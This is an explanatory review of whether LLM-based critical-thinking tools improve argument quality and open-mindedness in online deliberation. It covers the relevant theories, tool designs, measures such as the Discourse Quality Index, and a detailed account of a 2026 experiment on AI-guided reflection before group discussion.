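# Do AI Critical-Thinking Tools Improve Argument Quality and Open-Mindedness in Online Deliberation?

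## What the tools do and why they might work

In online deliberation, people exchange reasons about a shared question, usually one of policy. Governments run it as consultation, researchers run it as an experiment, and much of it happens unplanned in comment threads. Most software for it works on the discussion as a whole by sorting comments, hiding abusive ones or summarising what the group thinks. One example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. It takes the written opinions of a small group, drafts statements the group might accept, and predicts how each member would rank them.

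A critical-thinking tool is software built on a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that prompts individual participants to examine, defend or revise their own arguments. Its designers hope it will improve argument quality and open-mindedness. Higher-quality arguments give reasons, connect those reasons to the claim and answer objections. Open-mindedness is a willingness to consider opposing views and revise one's own. A tool may improve one without the other, since a person can become much better at arguing for a view without becoming more willing to give it up.

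Most experiments on these tools date from 2025 and 2026. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), people talked to a chatbot that prompted self-reflection before they joined a group discussion. Participants in experiments on the platform deliberation.io had a Socratic dialogue, in which the AI mainly asked questions about their reasoning and did not supply conclusions. The designs draw on older, conflicting ideas about how people reason.

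### Four kinds of tool

The most useful way to distinguish the tools is by what they require of the user. The four invented exchanges below all involve Joan, a fictional resident who thinks her fictional city should make its buses free.

The mildest tools have users answer questions about their own reasons and add little or nothing of substance.

> In this invented example, Joan writes that free buses would get people out of their cars. The chatbot asks how she knows that the fare is what keeps drivers off the bus. She admits that she is guessing, and that the drivers she knows complain about the wait. The chatbot then asks what would most worry someone who opposed free buses.

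Other tools return criticism of a draft comment just before the user posts it, and the user decides whether to revise.

> In an invented example, Joan writes in a draft, "Anyone against free buses doesn't care about the poor." The tool flags this for guessing at other people's motives and giving no reason for the policy. She changes it to "A monthly pass costs a cleaner in this city most of a day's pay."

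A tool can also take the opposing side itself, so that the user has to answer an opponent.

> In this invented example, the chatbot objects that the fare money could pay for a bus every ten minutes, which would help poor riders more than a free bus every half hour. Joan replies that some people cannot afford even the half-hourly bus. The chatbot asks why the city should not give free passes only to those people.

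Or the user changes sides and has to make the case that she rejects.

> In this invented example, the tool has Joan write the best argument against free buses. She writes, "It costs too much." Its chatbot replies that opponents usually want to spend the money on something else, and prompts her to name one such use. She adds that it could restore the evening services the city cut last year.

Many real systems mix these approaches, but the distinction matters for interpreting the experiments because it shows who supplies the arguments. Joan supplies her own when she answers questions, but an AI opponent also contributes arguments. If she changes her mind after facing one, it is hard to tell whether she reflected or the AI persuaded her. Feedback on drafts has a different weakness, which is that it can improve the text without changing the writer's thinking.

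### Three accounts of what reflection does

The case for the questioning tools draws on an idea that the political theorist Robert Goodin published in 2000 as "deliberation within". *Democratic Deliberation Within* (Goodin, 2003), a later version published as a book chapter, distinguishes the "external-collective" side of deliberation, in which people exchange reasons with each other, from the "internal-reflective" side. The internal side is the weighing of reasons for and against a course of action, which each person has to do in their own head, even in a meeting. Theorists of deliberative democracy had concentrated on the external side, and Goodin thought this left them with a problem they could not solve, since millions of people cannot all talk to one another.

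Ralston (2010), in *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation*, describes the remedies that Goodin rejected. One is to let a small sample deliberate and treat its conclusions as those of the whole population, but nobody can show that the population would have reached the same conclusions. Another is to let informal talk among citizens loosely influence formal institutions, which gives everyone a voice "but no one a hearing". Goodin instead proposed that people do much of their deliberating in their own minds. Others need not take part in the conversation if they are, in Goodin's phrase, "imaginatively present" in the mind of the person deliberating. Ralston adds that Goodin meant private reflection to complement discussion, not replace it.

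A little evidence supports the idea. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, followed a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. But this was only one jury, and the jurors were learning new facts as well as reflecting during the information phase, so we can't tell from the study how much of the change came from reflection.

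Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who proposed the argumentative theory of reasoning in 2011, are much more pessimistic about private thought. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the theory holds that human reasoning evolved largely for producing and evaluating justifications in argument with other people. Defending a position does little harm in a group, because someone else is defending a different one and the errors get caught. People who reason alone lack that check, so they mostly collect support for what they already think and may finish more convinced than they began. Goodin's chapter does have a section on the dangers of internal deliberation, but Mercier and Sperber see the danger as the normal result of reasoning alone.

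The last of the three accounts draws on the "illusion of explanatory depth," which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002: people believe they understand how things work until they have to explain them. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues applied this idea to politics. They asked people to explain, step by step, how a policy would produce its effects, and compared this with asking people to list their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Explaining the mechanism lowered people's confidence in their understanding and made their positions less extreme. This result is useful to designers of reflective tools because it suggests that a single well-chosen question might moderate people's views.

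The drop in people's ratings of their own understanding looks fairly dependable, but the moderation of their positions has not held up well. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to replicate the key experiments in three preregistered studies, published in *Psychological Science* in 2021. Their participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who spent seven minutes writing alone about what they knew and what they were assuming rated their understanding of the policy lower than people who had watched an unrelated video, but their stances were slightly more extreme, by 0.14 standard deviations. This result fits the same pattern, but it is a weak test of Fernbach's claim because the comparison was exploratory and the writing task did not call for a step-by-step explanation.

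### What happens when the AI asks "why do you think so?"

Suppose a tool asks Joan a simple Socratic question, "Why do you think so?" If Goodin is right, she will weigh her reasons, notice that other people have a stake in them, and should become more willing to hear those people. If Mercier and Sperber are right, she will look for arguments for her own side, produce several reasons for free buses and none against, and end up more confident. Fernbach's work suggests that "why" is the wrong question because it asks for a list of justifications, a task that Fernbach and colleagues contrasted with explanation. Their work suggests that asking "How exactly would free fares lead to fewer cars?" would show her the gaps in her understanding.

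The conflict is narrower than it looks because it depends largely on how the chatbot responds to Joan's reply. If it accepts whatever she writes, she is still reasoning by herself, but if it raises an objection, it gives her something like the opponent that Mercier and Sperber think reasoning needs. It is unclear whether a program can fill that role. Their theory is about argument between people, who have reputations to protect and can refuse to be convinced, and Joan may feel no need to justify herself to software.

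The accounts also imply different results. If people use the question to gather support for their own side, their argument quality could go up, since a comment with more reasons looks better justified, while their open-mindedness goes down. If the question shows them how little they know, they may soften their position and write less in its defence. An experiment that measured only argument quality or only open-mindedness would miss the effect on the other.

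### Asking instead of answering

The idea of a machine that asks questions predates the current experiments. It is distantly related to the method of Socrates, who compared his questioning to midwifery. Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) proposed an early version for language models in *Thinking Assistants*. They objected that AI systems hand over solutions when people facing a hard decision need help thinking it through.

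A later revision of the paper describes an experiment with 80 people recruited online, in four groups of 20. Everyone considered whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more for their next five years. The first group wrote in an empty text box. The second talked to a chatbot that only asked questions, the third to one that only gave advice, and the fourth to one that did both, asking questions informed by knowledge of the subject. Crowd workers who did not know which group a text came from rated the dialogues. The chatbot that did both produced the most reflective thinking.

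This result somewhat undercuts the slogan, since the chatbot that only asked questions was among those that did worse. The experiment was also small, its subject was a personal choice, and participants did not have to listen to an opponent. Park and colleagues then released an assistant for people choosing a research direction and collected 223 conversations. Users responded positively to about 65 percent of its messages. Most, however, kept expecting direct answers, a habit that any tool of this kind encounters, and those who did not adapt to being questioned were about half as engaged as those who did.

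In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) brought the idea into democratic theory by proposing what they call an AI Reflector. They start from a gap in the existing ways of finding out what the public wants. An opinion poll collects quick reactions to questions framed by the pollster. Deliberative polling adds information and discussion but keeps the fixed options. On Polis, a platform that Taiwan's government used when deciding how to regulate Uber, people can write their own statements and vote on other people's, but they have little occasion to reflect.

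An AI Reflector would work in two steps. In the elicitation step, people privately write answers to an open question, and a model prompts them to reflect on their answers by asking for clarification or justification, or by introducing testimony, counterarguments or conflicting facts. In the synthesis step, a model uses all the resulting texts to write a collective judgement that shows where people agree and where their differences cannot be reconciled. Only the elicitation step is a critical-thinking tool, and Revel and Pénigaud explicitly tie it to Goodin's "deliberation within", for which the model would serve as an inner assistant. They see advantages over the citizens' assembly, in which a randomly selected group meets over several weekends. Only about 8 to 13 percent of the people invited to an assembly accept, and those who attend may drift towards agreement out of conformity, whereas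 people reflecting privately have no group to conform to.

Revel and Pénigaud discuss at some length their worries about the model's influence on users. Users may give in to an objection simply because an AI raised it, and models invent facts and have political leanings. They ask how the reflective step can prompt deliberation without pushing people towards a particular view, and they suggest that trained human facilitators help look for coercion and overreliance in laboratory experiments. They also speculate that well-known errors might be useful because users who expect mistakes stay alert, though this seems optimistic. They acknowledge that a reflector supports internal deliberation, not mutual persuasion, and that even this needs testing. Revel later became one of the two senior authors on the Google DeepMind experiment, which tested only the elicitation step.

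In a rival design, the model would argue. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the criticism that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string together likely words without understanding them. Musi and colleagues accept this description but want the models to be reasonable. In their example, a child asks ChatGPT how to convince her parents that she needs a new smartphone. In April 2025, ChatGPT responded with a five-part persuasion strategy. It did not ask how old she was or why she wanted the phone, and it offered no argument on the parents' side. When Musi and colleagues asked instead whether a child should buy a new iPhone, ChatGPT gave a balanced list of considerations, so whether it treated the issue critically depended on how the user phrased the request.

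They set three principles for a better design: relevance (arguments that fit the task and its context), responsibility (evidence for claims) and freedom (moves that keep the conversation open). To apply these, they wrote a prompt for four characters. A Socratic parrot challenges the user's starting points, a Cynical parrot rebuts the user's arguments, an Eclectic parrot offers alternatives and an Aristotelian parrot looks for fallacies. This is close to Mercier and Sperber's thinking, because the user has to respond to opposition from several directions.

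Musi and colleagues tried the prompt on three models, with no users involved. In the sample dialogues, the child says that all her friends have new phones, and the Cynical parrot doubts that this is a good reason, as intended. The Eclectic parrot then suggests that she look into the educational uses of a newer phone, because that "might present a stronger case" to her parents. She may well leave with a better argument for the conclusion she started with, which the argumentative theory gives reason to fear. Musi and colleagues also hold that the parrots can improve a user's reasoning without always being accurate. That seems too generous, because a false charge of fallacy can lead someone to abandon a sound argument.

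### The 2026 prototypes

Several groups have since built working systems along these lines. A working prototype shows that a design is feasible, but it is not evidence that the design affects how people argue or listen.

*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia, 2026) describes a tool that responds to students' drafts with Socratic questions. For example, a student who writes that shared documents are confusing, especially big spreadsheets, gets questions such as whether the confusion comes from the sharing or from the spreadsheet. She cannot reply to the questions, only revise her text, and the software redraws a map of her claims and their support as she does. Once she submits, her claims join a discourse graph, which connects everyone's arguments. The deliberate pause before posting is the interesting feature. Bhatia and colleagues present the system as a conceptual design and leave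 its evaluation to future work.

ArgsBase, from the University of Groningen, is more like the parrots, and one of its designers also worked on that paper. The user debates with two language models while a third moderates and gives the user at least one of every three turns. A side panel lists points of agreement and open questions. In *ARGSBASE*, Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026) had 12 people try the tool and fill in a feedback form, and all 12 agreed that it had helped them consider multiple perspectives. The study had no comparison group and didn't examine participants' arguments before and after, so this result is better evidence that people liked the tool than that they reasoned better.

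CONSIDER, a tool built at Oxford, gives users an AI opponent for disagreements such as abortion or war, where people's positions are part of who they are. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the session into five stages. First, the user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete case. Second, a model draws out her view and the values behind it, and she confirms or corrects the summary. Third, a separate model writes a profile of someone who disagrees with her, so that the opponent has a settled position before the argument begins and doesn't simply invert her wording. Fourth, she argues with this opponent. The session ends with an analysis of where the two sides differed. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and identified several risks, such as users treating the exchange as a contest to win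 or holding their views more firmly when they feel attacked. No one has yet tested which of these happen, or how often.

Following John Stuart Mill, Hohnen-Ford and colleagues hold that meeting serious opposition is worthwhile even for a person who keeps her view, because she then understands it better. So they do not intend CONSIDER to make people more moderate, and they are suspicious of studies that count movement towards the middle of a scale as success. Someone may go from 7 to 4 on a question about immigration after a short chat because she reconsidered, grew tired of the conversation, or deferred to a confident-sounding machine, and her score would be the same in each case.

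## How argument quality and open-mindedness are measured

Whether a critical-thinking tool works depends partly on how researchers define success. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), a widely used measure of argument quality based on the ideas of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects accepts its consequences, and that people find such norms by giving and criticising reasons. Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on parliamentary speeches, and later researchers adapted it to online discussion.

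### The Discourse Quality Index

Coders read one speech or comment at a time and look for a demand, meaning a proposal about what people should or should not do. They score only contributions that contain a demand, giving each one a code in each of seven categories.

Suppose that in a discussion of free buses, a resident called Omar argues that the city should spend the fare money on running buses more often. Here are two possible replies from Joan.

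> Bare comment: "The city should make the buses free. Let's just get on with it."

> Reasoned comment: "The buses should be free because some of the poorest people here can't afford the fare and have to walk to work. Omar has a fair point that the money could pay for more buses, but more buses won't help people who can't afford to ride them."

| Category | Codes | Bare | Reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
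| Participation | 0 = an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1 = normal | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 = no reason; 1 = a reason with no clear link to the demand; 2 = one complete justification; 3 = two or more | 0 | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0 = interests of a particular group; 1 = neutral; 2a = greatest good of the greatest number; 2b = help for the least advantaged | 1 | 0 and 2b |
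| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0 = only negative remarks; 1 = neutral; 2 = at least one positive remark | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for other people's demands | Same as above | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 = ignores them; 1 = degrades them; 2 = acknowledges them neutrally; 3 = values them | 0 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 = holds to a position; 1 = offers a compromise that belongs to another debate; 2 = offers one that fits this debate | 0 | 0 |

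Some of these codes are debatable. A generous coder might count the answer to Omar as a second complete justification and give the reasoned comment a 3 for justification. The comment scores 3 rather than 2 on counterarguments only because it includes the words "a fair point". It gets no points for constructive politics because Joan offers no compromise, although a good argument doesn't have to include one.

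Steenbergen and colleagues calculated a single score by adding up only the categories that varied and tended to rise and fall together. Their shortest version combines level of justification, respect for groups and one point for any appeal to the common good, for a maximum of 6. Joan's bare comment scores 1 and her reasoned comment scores 4, which was also the median for 56 speeches in a 1998 House of Commons debate on women's issues. It is hard to know whether 4 is a good score because, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out, deliberation researchers have never established thresholds for high and low quality. The index is therefore more useful for comparing discussions than for grading one.

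The codes also do not depend on whether Joan is right. Her comment would still score 2 for justification if the fare turned out to keep nobody off the buses. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that the index leaves out the substance of arguments. It also leaves out sincerity, which Habermas considered essential, because coders cannot observe what a speaker thinks.

### Ratings, counts and comparisons

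A much simpler method is to ask readers to rate how thoughtful a comment is from 1 to 5, but each reader then has to decide what "thoughtful" means. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues (2024) used more specific criteria for transcripts of video discussions. Their raters scored whether a contribution included examples or anecdotes, introduced new ideas, built on earlier statements and seemed likely to improve the discussion that followed. They called the first criterion "justification", but the term has a different meaning in the DQI. A story about a cleaner who walks to work at five in the morning could get full marks for justification from Gelauff's raters, whereas a DQI coder gives a conclusion supported only by illustrations a 1 out of 3.

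Researchers can also count the distinct arguments in a comment. This is a reasonable way to test whether a tool made people think of more considerations, but a comment can score high by listing many arguments without explaining any of them. For example, a comment that said free buses would cut traffic, help the poor, please tourists and speed up boarding would count as four arguments.

Another approach avoids scales altogether. Judges see two arguments on the same topic and pick the better one, which is easier than giving each a number and tends to produce more consistent data. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the choices into scores. It assigns each argument a positive strength, γ, and sets the probability that a judge prefers argument i to argument j as:

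P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices, so it can rank two arguments that nobody compared directly, as long as other comparisons connect them. The scores are relative, since doubling every strength would leave the probabilities unchanged. If all fifty comments in a set are bad, the best one still ranks first, and you can't tell from its score that they are bad.

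### How language models came to do the scoring

Human coders are slow, and they disagree with each other. Two of the DQI's designers coded the House of Commons debate separately and agreed on 91.5 percent of 504 judgements. This figure makes the coding look more reliable than it was, because a third of the judgements were in categories where every speech received the same code. The two coders agreed on level of justification 73 percent of the time. The eight research assistants who rated statements for Gelauff and colleagues showed only weak to moderate agreement.

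Early attempts at automation used models trained on comments that people had already coded. *AQuA* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) used about 13,000 German Facebook comments to train 20 small additions to a language model, each of which detects one feature, such as a justification, a proposed solution or sarcasm. It scores each feature from 0 to 3, multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and rescales the total to run from 0 to 5. Each weight is the correlation between trained coders' labels for that feature and crowd workers' judgments of whether the comments enriched the discussion, so the weights reflect the opinions of ordinary readers.

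The resulting weights are a little odd. Proposing a solution counts most (0.40), followed by justification (0.29), while expressions of respect barely count (0.007). References to the content of other people's comments have a slightly negative weight (−0.03). Joan's DQI score rises when she takes up Omar's argument, but on AQuA the reference to it slightly lowers her score, and only the reasons she gives along the way raise it.

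Newer language models can apply a coding scheme from written instructions. Gelauff and colleagues had GPT-4 and research assistants rate the same statements. GPT-4's ratings were closer to the average of the remaining raters than a typical single rater's were, but groups of three people did better on every criterion. Scoring a 45-minute discussion with GPT-4 cost less than $4. GPT-4 gave lower scores than people did for examples and new ideas, and higher scores for building on earlier statements. GPT-4 and people also judge constructiveness somewhat differently, which matters for tools that give feedback on drafts.

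*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 models on nearly 14,000 pairs of arguments that crowd workers had already compared. The best model's choices agreed with the human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Bradley-Terry scores from its choices correlated with the human ones at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the statistic. Because only one person had judged each pair, we don't know how well a second person would have matched those judgments, which makes these mediocre-looking results hard to interpret.

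*Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares human–model agreement with agreement between people. Two trained people and a panel of four models coded 200 House of Commons contributions on three DQI categories. Measured by AC1, which like kappa corrects for chance, the two people agreed at 0.78 on justification, 0.94 on respect for groups and 0.48 on counterarguments. The models agreed with the lead coder almost as well, at 0.74, 0.89 and 0.48. Measured by kappa, however, the two people agreed at only 0.12, 0.25 and 0.05. Kappa is much lower because most contributions fell under a single code, so it counts most of the agreement as chance. Liu had planned to rely mainly on kappa and switched to AC1 for this reason. The switch is defensible, but when nearly every contribution gets the same code,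 high agreement is weak evidence that the people or the models can identify the exceptions.

The coders' main disagreement was over counterarguments. The lead coder gave the top code to 47.5 percent of the contributions and the second coder gave it to 1 percent, although both followed the same instructions. Liu attributes this to the wording of the instructions, which left it unclear whether a speaker has to name the opposing view in order to answer it. The disagreement makes it harder to evaluate critical-thinking tools, because answering objections is a large part of what they are meant to teach.

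A model's total score can also agree fairly well with human scores even when one of its component scores does not. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model's total DQI scores correlated with human scores at 0.70, but its scores for respect towards groups correlated at 0.05. Random errors of this kind mostly make a real effect harder to detect. A consistent bias is worse. If the judging model gives higher scores to the style of writing that the tool encourages, the tool will appear to improve arguments when it has only changed their style.

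### What a high score proves

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,320 discussions in which groups of five language-model agents deliberated on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered, such as climate policy and health care. By AQuA scores, the models deliberated about as well as people do. Their average was 2.939, compared with 2.980 for the human reference, a set of 910 contributions to a deliberative poll called Europolis.

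Flechtner then applied a different measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, which isn't based on the transcript. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options, both before and after the discussion. For every pair of participants, one correlation measures how similar their ratings are, and another measures how similar their rankings are. The index equals 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations, so a group scores well if pairs agree about policies to the same degree that they agree about considerations. Human assemblies gained about 0.10. The AI groups gained about 0.03, even when their instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation. The agents' contributions were courteous and well justified, but the agents began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human groups and rarely defended incompatible positions, so they had little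 to settle.

A high score on AQuA or the DQI means that a text has features such as reasons, links between reasons and claims, and civil replies. When a person writes the text, these features are some evidence of thought, because producing them usually takes effort. A language model can produce them without that effort, so they are much weaker evidence if an AI wrote or suggested some of the words. Scores are therefore easier to trust when they come from a discussion where people type their own messages without AI than when a chatbot has just helped improve a draft.

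The indices can also miss good deliberation. When Behrendt and colleagues ran AQuA on the Europolis transcripts, the three lowest-scoring contributions were all questions, including one from a participant who admitted not knowing what the group was discussing. DQI coders leave clarifying questions unscored. Asking such a question may be the most open-minded thing a person does in a discussion, but it would not raise their score on either index.

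### Measures of open-mindedness

Researchers usually measure open-mindedness with surveys, and the most common item asks for the person's position on the issue. A stance shift is the change between two such answers. Averaging can hide shifts in opposite directions. If three people move from 7 to 5 on a seven-point scale and three others move from 1 to 3, everyone has moderated by two points, but the group's average position is still 4. The size of a shift also doesn't show whether someone became more moderate. If Joan moves from 5 to 7, she has shifted as far as the others but become more extreme.

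Other survey items concern empathy for opponents or understanding of their reasons, and a person can have one without the other. Joan could sympathise with a bus driver who fears for his job without knowing why he thinks free fares threaten it, while a campaign strategist could understand his reasons and not care about him. Understanding is also hard to measure by asking people, since they tend to overrate their own. A more convincing test would be to have Joan write out the driver's case and let drivers judge whether she got it right.

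Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and may need revising, and it differs from uncertainty. A person could be nearly sure of their view on free buses and still know what evidence would change their mind, while someone with no firm opinion may have no interest in forming a better one.

Participants' willingness to talk again shows whether they found the conversation bearable, though some may want another round because they expect to win it. Behaviour such as donating part of their study payment is harder to fake because it costs them money, but its meaning depends on who receives the donation. Giving to a group that brings opponents together may reflect openness, but giving to the other side's campaign could simply mean that the AI was persuasive.

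All of these measures rely on the person whose open-mindedness is being measured. The Listening Quality Index, which Scudder proposed in 2022, also includes whether the speaker feels heard, so Omar's experience would affect how Joan's listening is rated.

Of all these measures, stance shift is the easiest to mistake for open-mindedness. DemNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI* defines self-reflection as examining one's own values and beliefs "with openness to changing one's mind", which does not require actually changing it. Joan might take Omar's objection seriously, look up the city's transport budget, find that fares bring in too little to pay for many extra buses, and keep her view. She would have been open-minded, but her stance shift would be zero. She might also stop supporting free buses as soon as she hears that a politician she admires opposes them, which would register as a large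 shift even though she hadn't thought about the policy.

Open-mindedness depends on whether a person would have changed their view if the reasons had been better. A before-and-after survey can't show that, but an experiment could get closer by giving some people strong objections and others weak ones. Open-minded people should change their views more in response to the strong objections. If both sets of objections change people's views equally, something other than the quality of the objections is causing the change.

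### Reading an effect size

These measures use different scales, so researchers often report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. Li and colleagues found a d of 0.31 in favour of discussion groups whose members had first reflected with an AI, compared with groups whose members had watched an unrelated video. If the scores in both conditions are normally distributed with the same spread, about 62 percent of the AI groups scored above the average control group, compared with the 50 percent expected if there were no effect. This does not mean that the AI helped 62 percent of the groups, since no group took part in both conditions.

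The size of d also depends on whether researchers compare groups or individuals. The AI groups scored 0.23 points higher on the DQI. The difference was the same when Li and colleagues analysed individual participants, but d fell to 0.22. Individuals vary more than group averages do, so the same difference is smaller relative to the spread. A difference of 0.23 points would result if about one message in four scored one point higher in one of the seven categories.

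## AI-guided reflection before a group discussion

Those figures come from an experiment that Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and MIT, published in October 2026. It tested whether seven minutes of private conversation with a chatbot that asks questions improves the discussion people have afterwards. The chatbot took no part in the discussion and participants typed their own messages, so it could improve the discussion only by influencing participants beforehand.

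### How the experiment worked

Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Some dropped out before the discussion or were in groups that did not finish, which left 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Losses were similar in every condition. The experiment ran on an open-source platform for live studies in which people interact with each other and with language models, which Qian and Tsai (2025) describe in *Deliberate Lab*.

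Each participant considered one of three policies. One would require many people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, to work, study or do community service. Another would let local police use live facial recognition in public places. The last would end federal funding for public broadcasters such as NPR and PBS. The briefing for participants explained that Congress had already withdrawn the broadcasting money in 2025. The topics came from an experiment on AI manipulation that Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

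Participants first read a short, neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They answered no other questions at this point, because a longer survey might itself have started them reflecting. The next seven minutes differed by condition:

- In 128 groups, each member talked privately to the chatbot.
- In 132 groups, each member wrote alone in answer to three questions: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason.
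- In 131 groups, each member watched an unrelated video.

Everyone then took a survey, discussed the policy by text for ten minutes with two others from their condition, and took a final survey. The session lasted about half an hour.

The writing groups are an active control. They saw the same three questions as the chatbot users, so a difference between the two conditions should come from the conversation and not from the questions alone. The video groups show what happens when people do not reflect.

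Where possible, the software put at least one supporter and one opponent in every group. Volunteers' opinions on facial recognition and broadcasting were too lopsided to do this every time, so some groups went ahead without opposing views. Overall, 303 groups were two-sided and 88 were one-sided, and about three-quarters of the one-sided groups discussed broadcasting.

### The chatbot's instructions

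The chatbot ran on gemma-4-31b-it, an open model from Google. Li and colleagues published its full instructions, which describe it as a "reflection partner" that helps users state their view clearly, separate what they know from what they assume, and understand how opponents reason. The instructions tell it not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the user's position, or try to make the user less extreme.

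Under the instructions, the chatbot may ask once for the main reason behind a view but should not keep asking "why do you think that?" It can instead ask how the policy would work in practice, step by step. This follows Fernbach's distinction between explaining how a policy works and giving reasons for supporting it.

To bring in opposing views, the chatbot can invite the user to imagine how someone else would reason, or it can introduce one competing consideration itself. It should not raise one objection after another, since users might feel attacked and become defensive. Its replies are two or three sentences long, and it asks a question only if the answer would deepen the user's thinking. After about five minutes, it starts summing up the user's view.

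Besides asking questions, the chatbot could supply an argument, and it helped users put their position into words shortly before they had to defend it. It was more limited than the AI Reflector that Revel and Pénigaud proposed, because it had no web access and was not meant to answer factual questions. When a user asked a factual question, it suggested a search and asked the user to report back.

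### Discussion quality

The main outcome was an adapted DQI score. Li and colleagues replaced the interruption category, which makes little sense in a text chat, with one for whether a message responds to other people. A language model scored every message about the policy, and a group's score was the average across its messages.

The AI groups scored 0.23 points higher than the video groups (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.39), which is the d of 0.31 mentioned earlier. They scored 0.19 points higher than the writing groups (d = 0.27, interval 0.02 to 0.37). The experiment detected no difference between the writing and video groups (d = 0.05). Li and colleagues state at one point that solitary reflection makes deliberation worse, but their estimate for the writing groups relative to the video groups is slightly above zero.

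The lead over the video groups held up in every alternative analysis, but the lead over the writing groups is less secure. It narrowly missed statistical significance when each participant counted equally instead of each message (0.18 points, p = 0.054) and when Li and colleagues analysed individuals instead of groups (0.16 points, p = 0.067). Both estimates were still positive, so the finding may well be right, but its statistical significance depends on fairly small choices about how to average.

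It is also unclear which aspect of the discussions improved. The AI groups scored higher than the video groups on level of justification (d = 0.22), efforts to build consensus (d = 0.21) and respect for counterarguments (d = 0.20). These three categories account for 0.19 of the 0.23-point difference, but none was individually significant. Across seven categories and three pairs of conditions, the only significant result was that the AI groups justified their positions better than the writing groups (d = 0.27, p = 0.035). With 21 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance. Li and colleagues designed the experiment to detect effects of about 0.3, so it would miss an effect of 0.2 more than half the time.

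In two-sided groups, where people disagreed, the AI condition outperformed the video condition by 0.27 points (d = 0.38), compared with 0.03 points in one-sided groups. This makes sense, because preparing for objections is of little use if nobody objects. But the evidence that the two effects differ is weak. With only 88 one-sided groups, the confidence interval for their effect runs from −0.27 to 0.32, which includes both zero and the 0.27 points found in two-sided groups. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference between the two effects at 0.24 points, with an interval from about −0.11 to 0.59. Most of the one-sided groups also discussed broadcasting, so the topic could explain the difference instead of the agreement.

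Neither the number of messages nor the share of off-topic ones differed significantly between conditions, so the AI groups did not improve simply by talking more or staying on topic. Their advantage also held for contributors at every level, from weakest to strongest. Writing alone mainly raised scores near the top, which suggests that it helped people who could already question themselves, though Li and colleagues treat this pattern as tentative.

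Two matched pairs of participants illustrate the difference. In the Medicaid pair, both people started mildly in favour of the work requirement, at 5 out of 7, and admitted knowing little about it. One told the chatbot that people who receive help should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how the requirement would work in practice, and the participant admitted having only abstract arguments. When the participant later said that health leads to wealth, the chatbot asked how that fitted with the principle. The participant then noticed that people need to be healthy to work, but would have to work to keep their health care. In the group, this participant argued that the logic was sound but that putting it into practice could cause several problems. This participant's messages averaged 6.23 points.

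The other participant wrote alone and joined the discussion still wondering what the old policy had been. This person later admitted, "I suppose I should actually read the law." Their messages averaged only 4.50 points on the DQI, much lower than the chatbot user's. But they may have been more open-minded, since they moved from 5 to 3 over the course of the study, while the chatbot user moved from 5 to 4.

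In the facial recognition pair, both people began and ended strongly opposed. The chatbot suggested that supporters might accept some loss of privacy if police could identify suspects quickly, and its user later acknowledged that benefit in the group (7.40 points). The person who wrote alone had thought of much the same benefit, but it does not appear in the group messages that Li and colleagues quote (3.80 points). If this pair is typical, the chatbot helped more by getting people to use the other side's argument than by revealing it to them. But Li and colleagues chose the examples, and two pairs are too few to show whether it is typical.

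### How participants saw their opponents

In the surveys, people reported how far they could empathise with someone who held the opposite view and how well they understood that person's reasons. The table gives the advantage of AI reflection as Cohen's d, with an asterisk where p was below 0.05.

| Measure and comparison | Before the discussion | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, compared with video | 0.07 | 0.14 |
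| Empathy, compared with writing alone | 0.15* | 0.15* |
| Understanding opponents' reasons, compared with video | 0.16* | 0.13 |
| Understanding opponents' reasons, compared with writing alone | 0.17* | 0.13 |

Before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot felt they understood their opponents better than people who had written alone or watched a video. They also reported more empathy than those who had written alone, but not detectably more than those who had watched a video. All of these effects are small, at most about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

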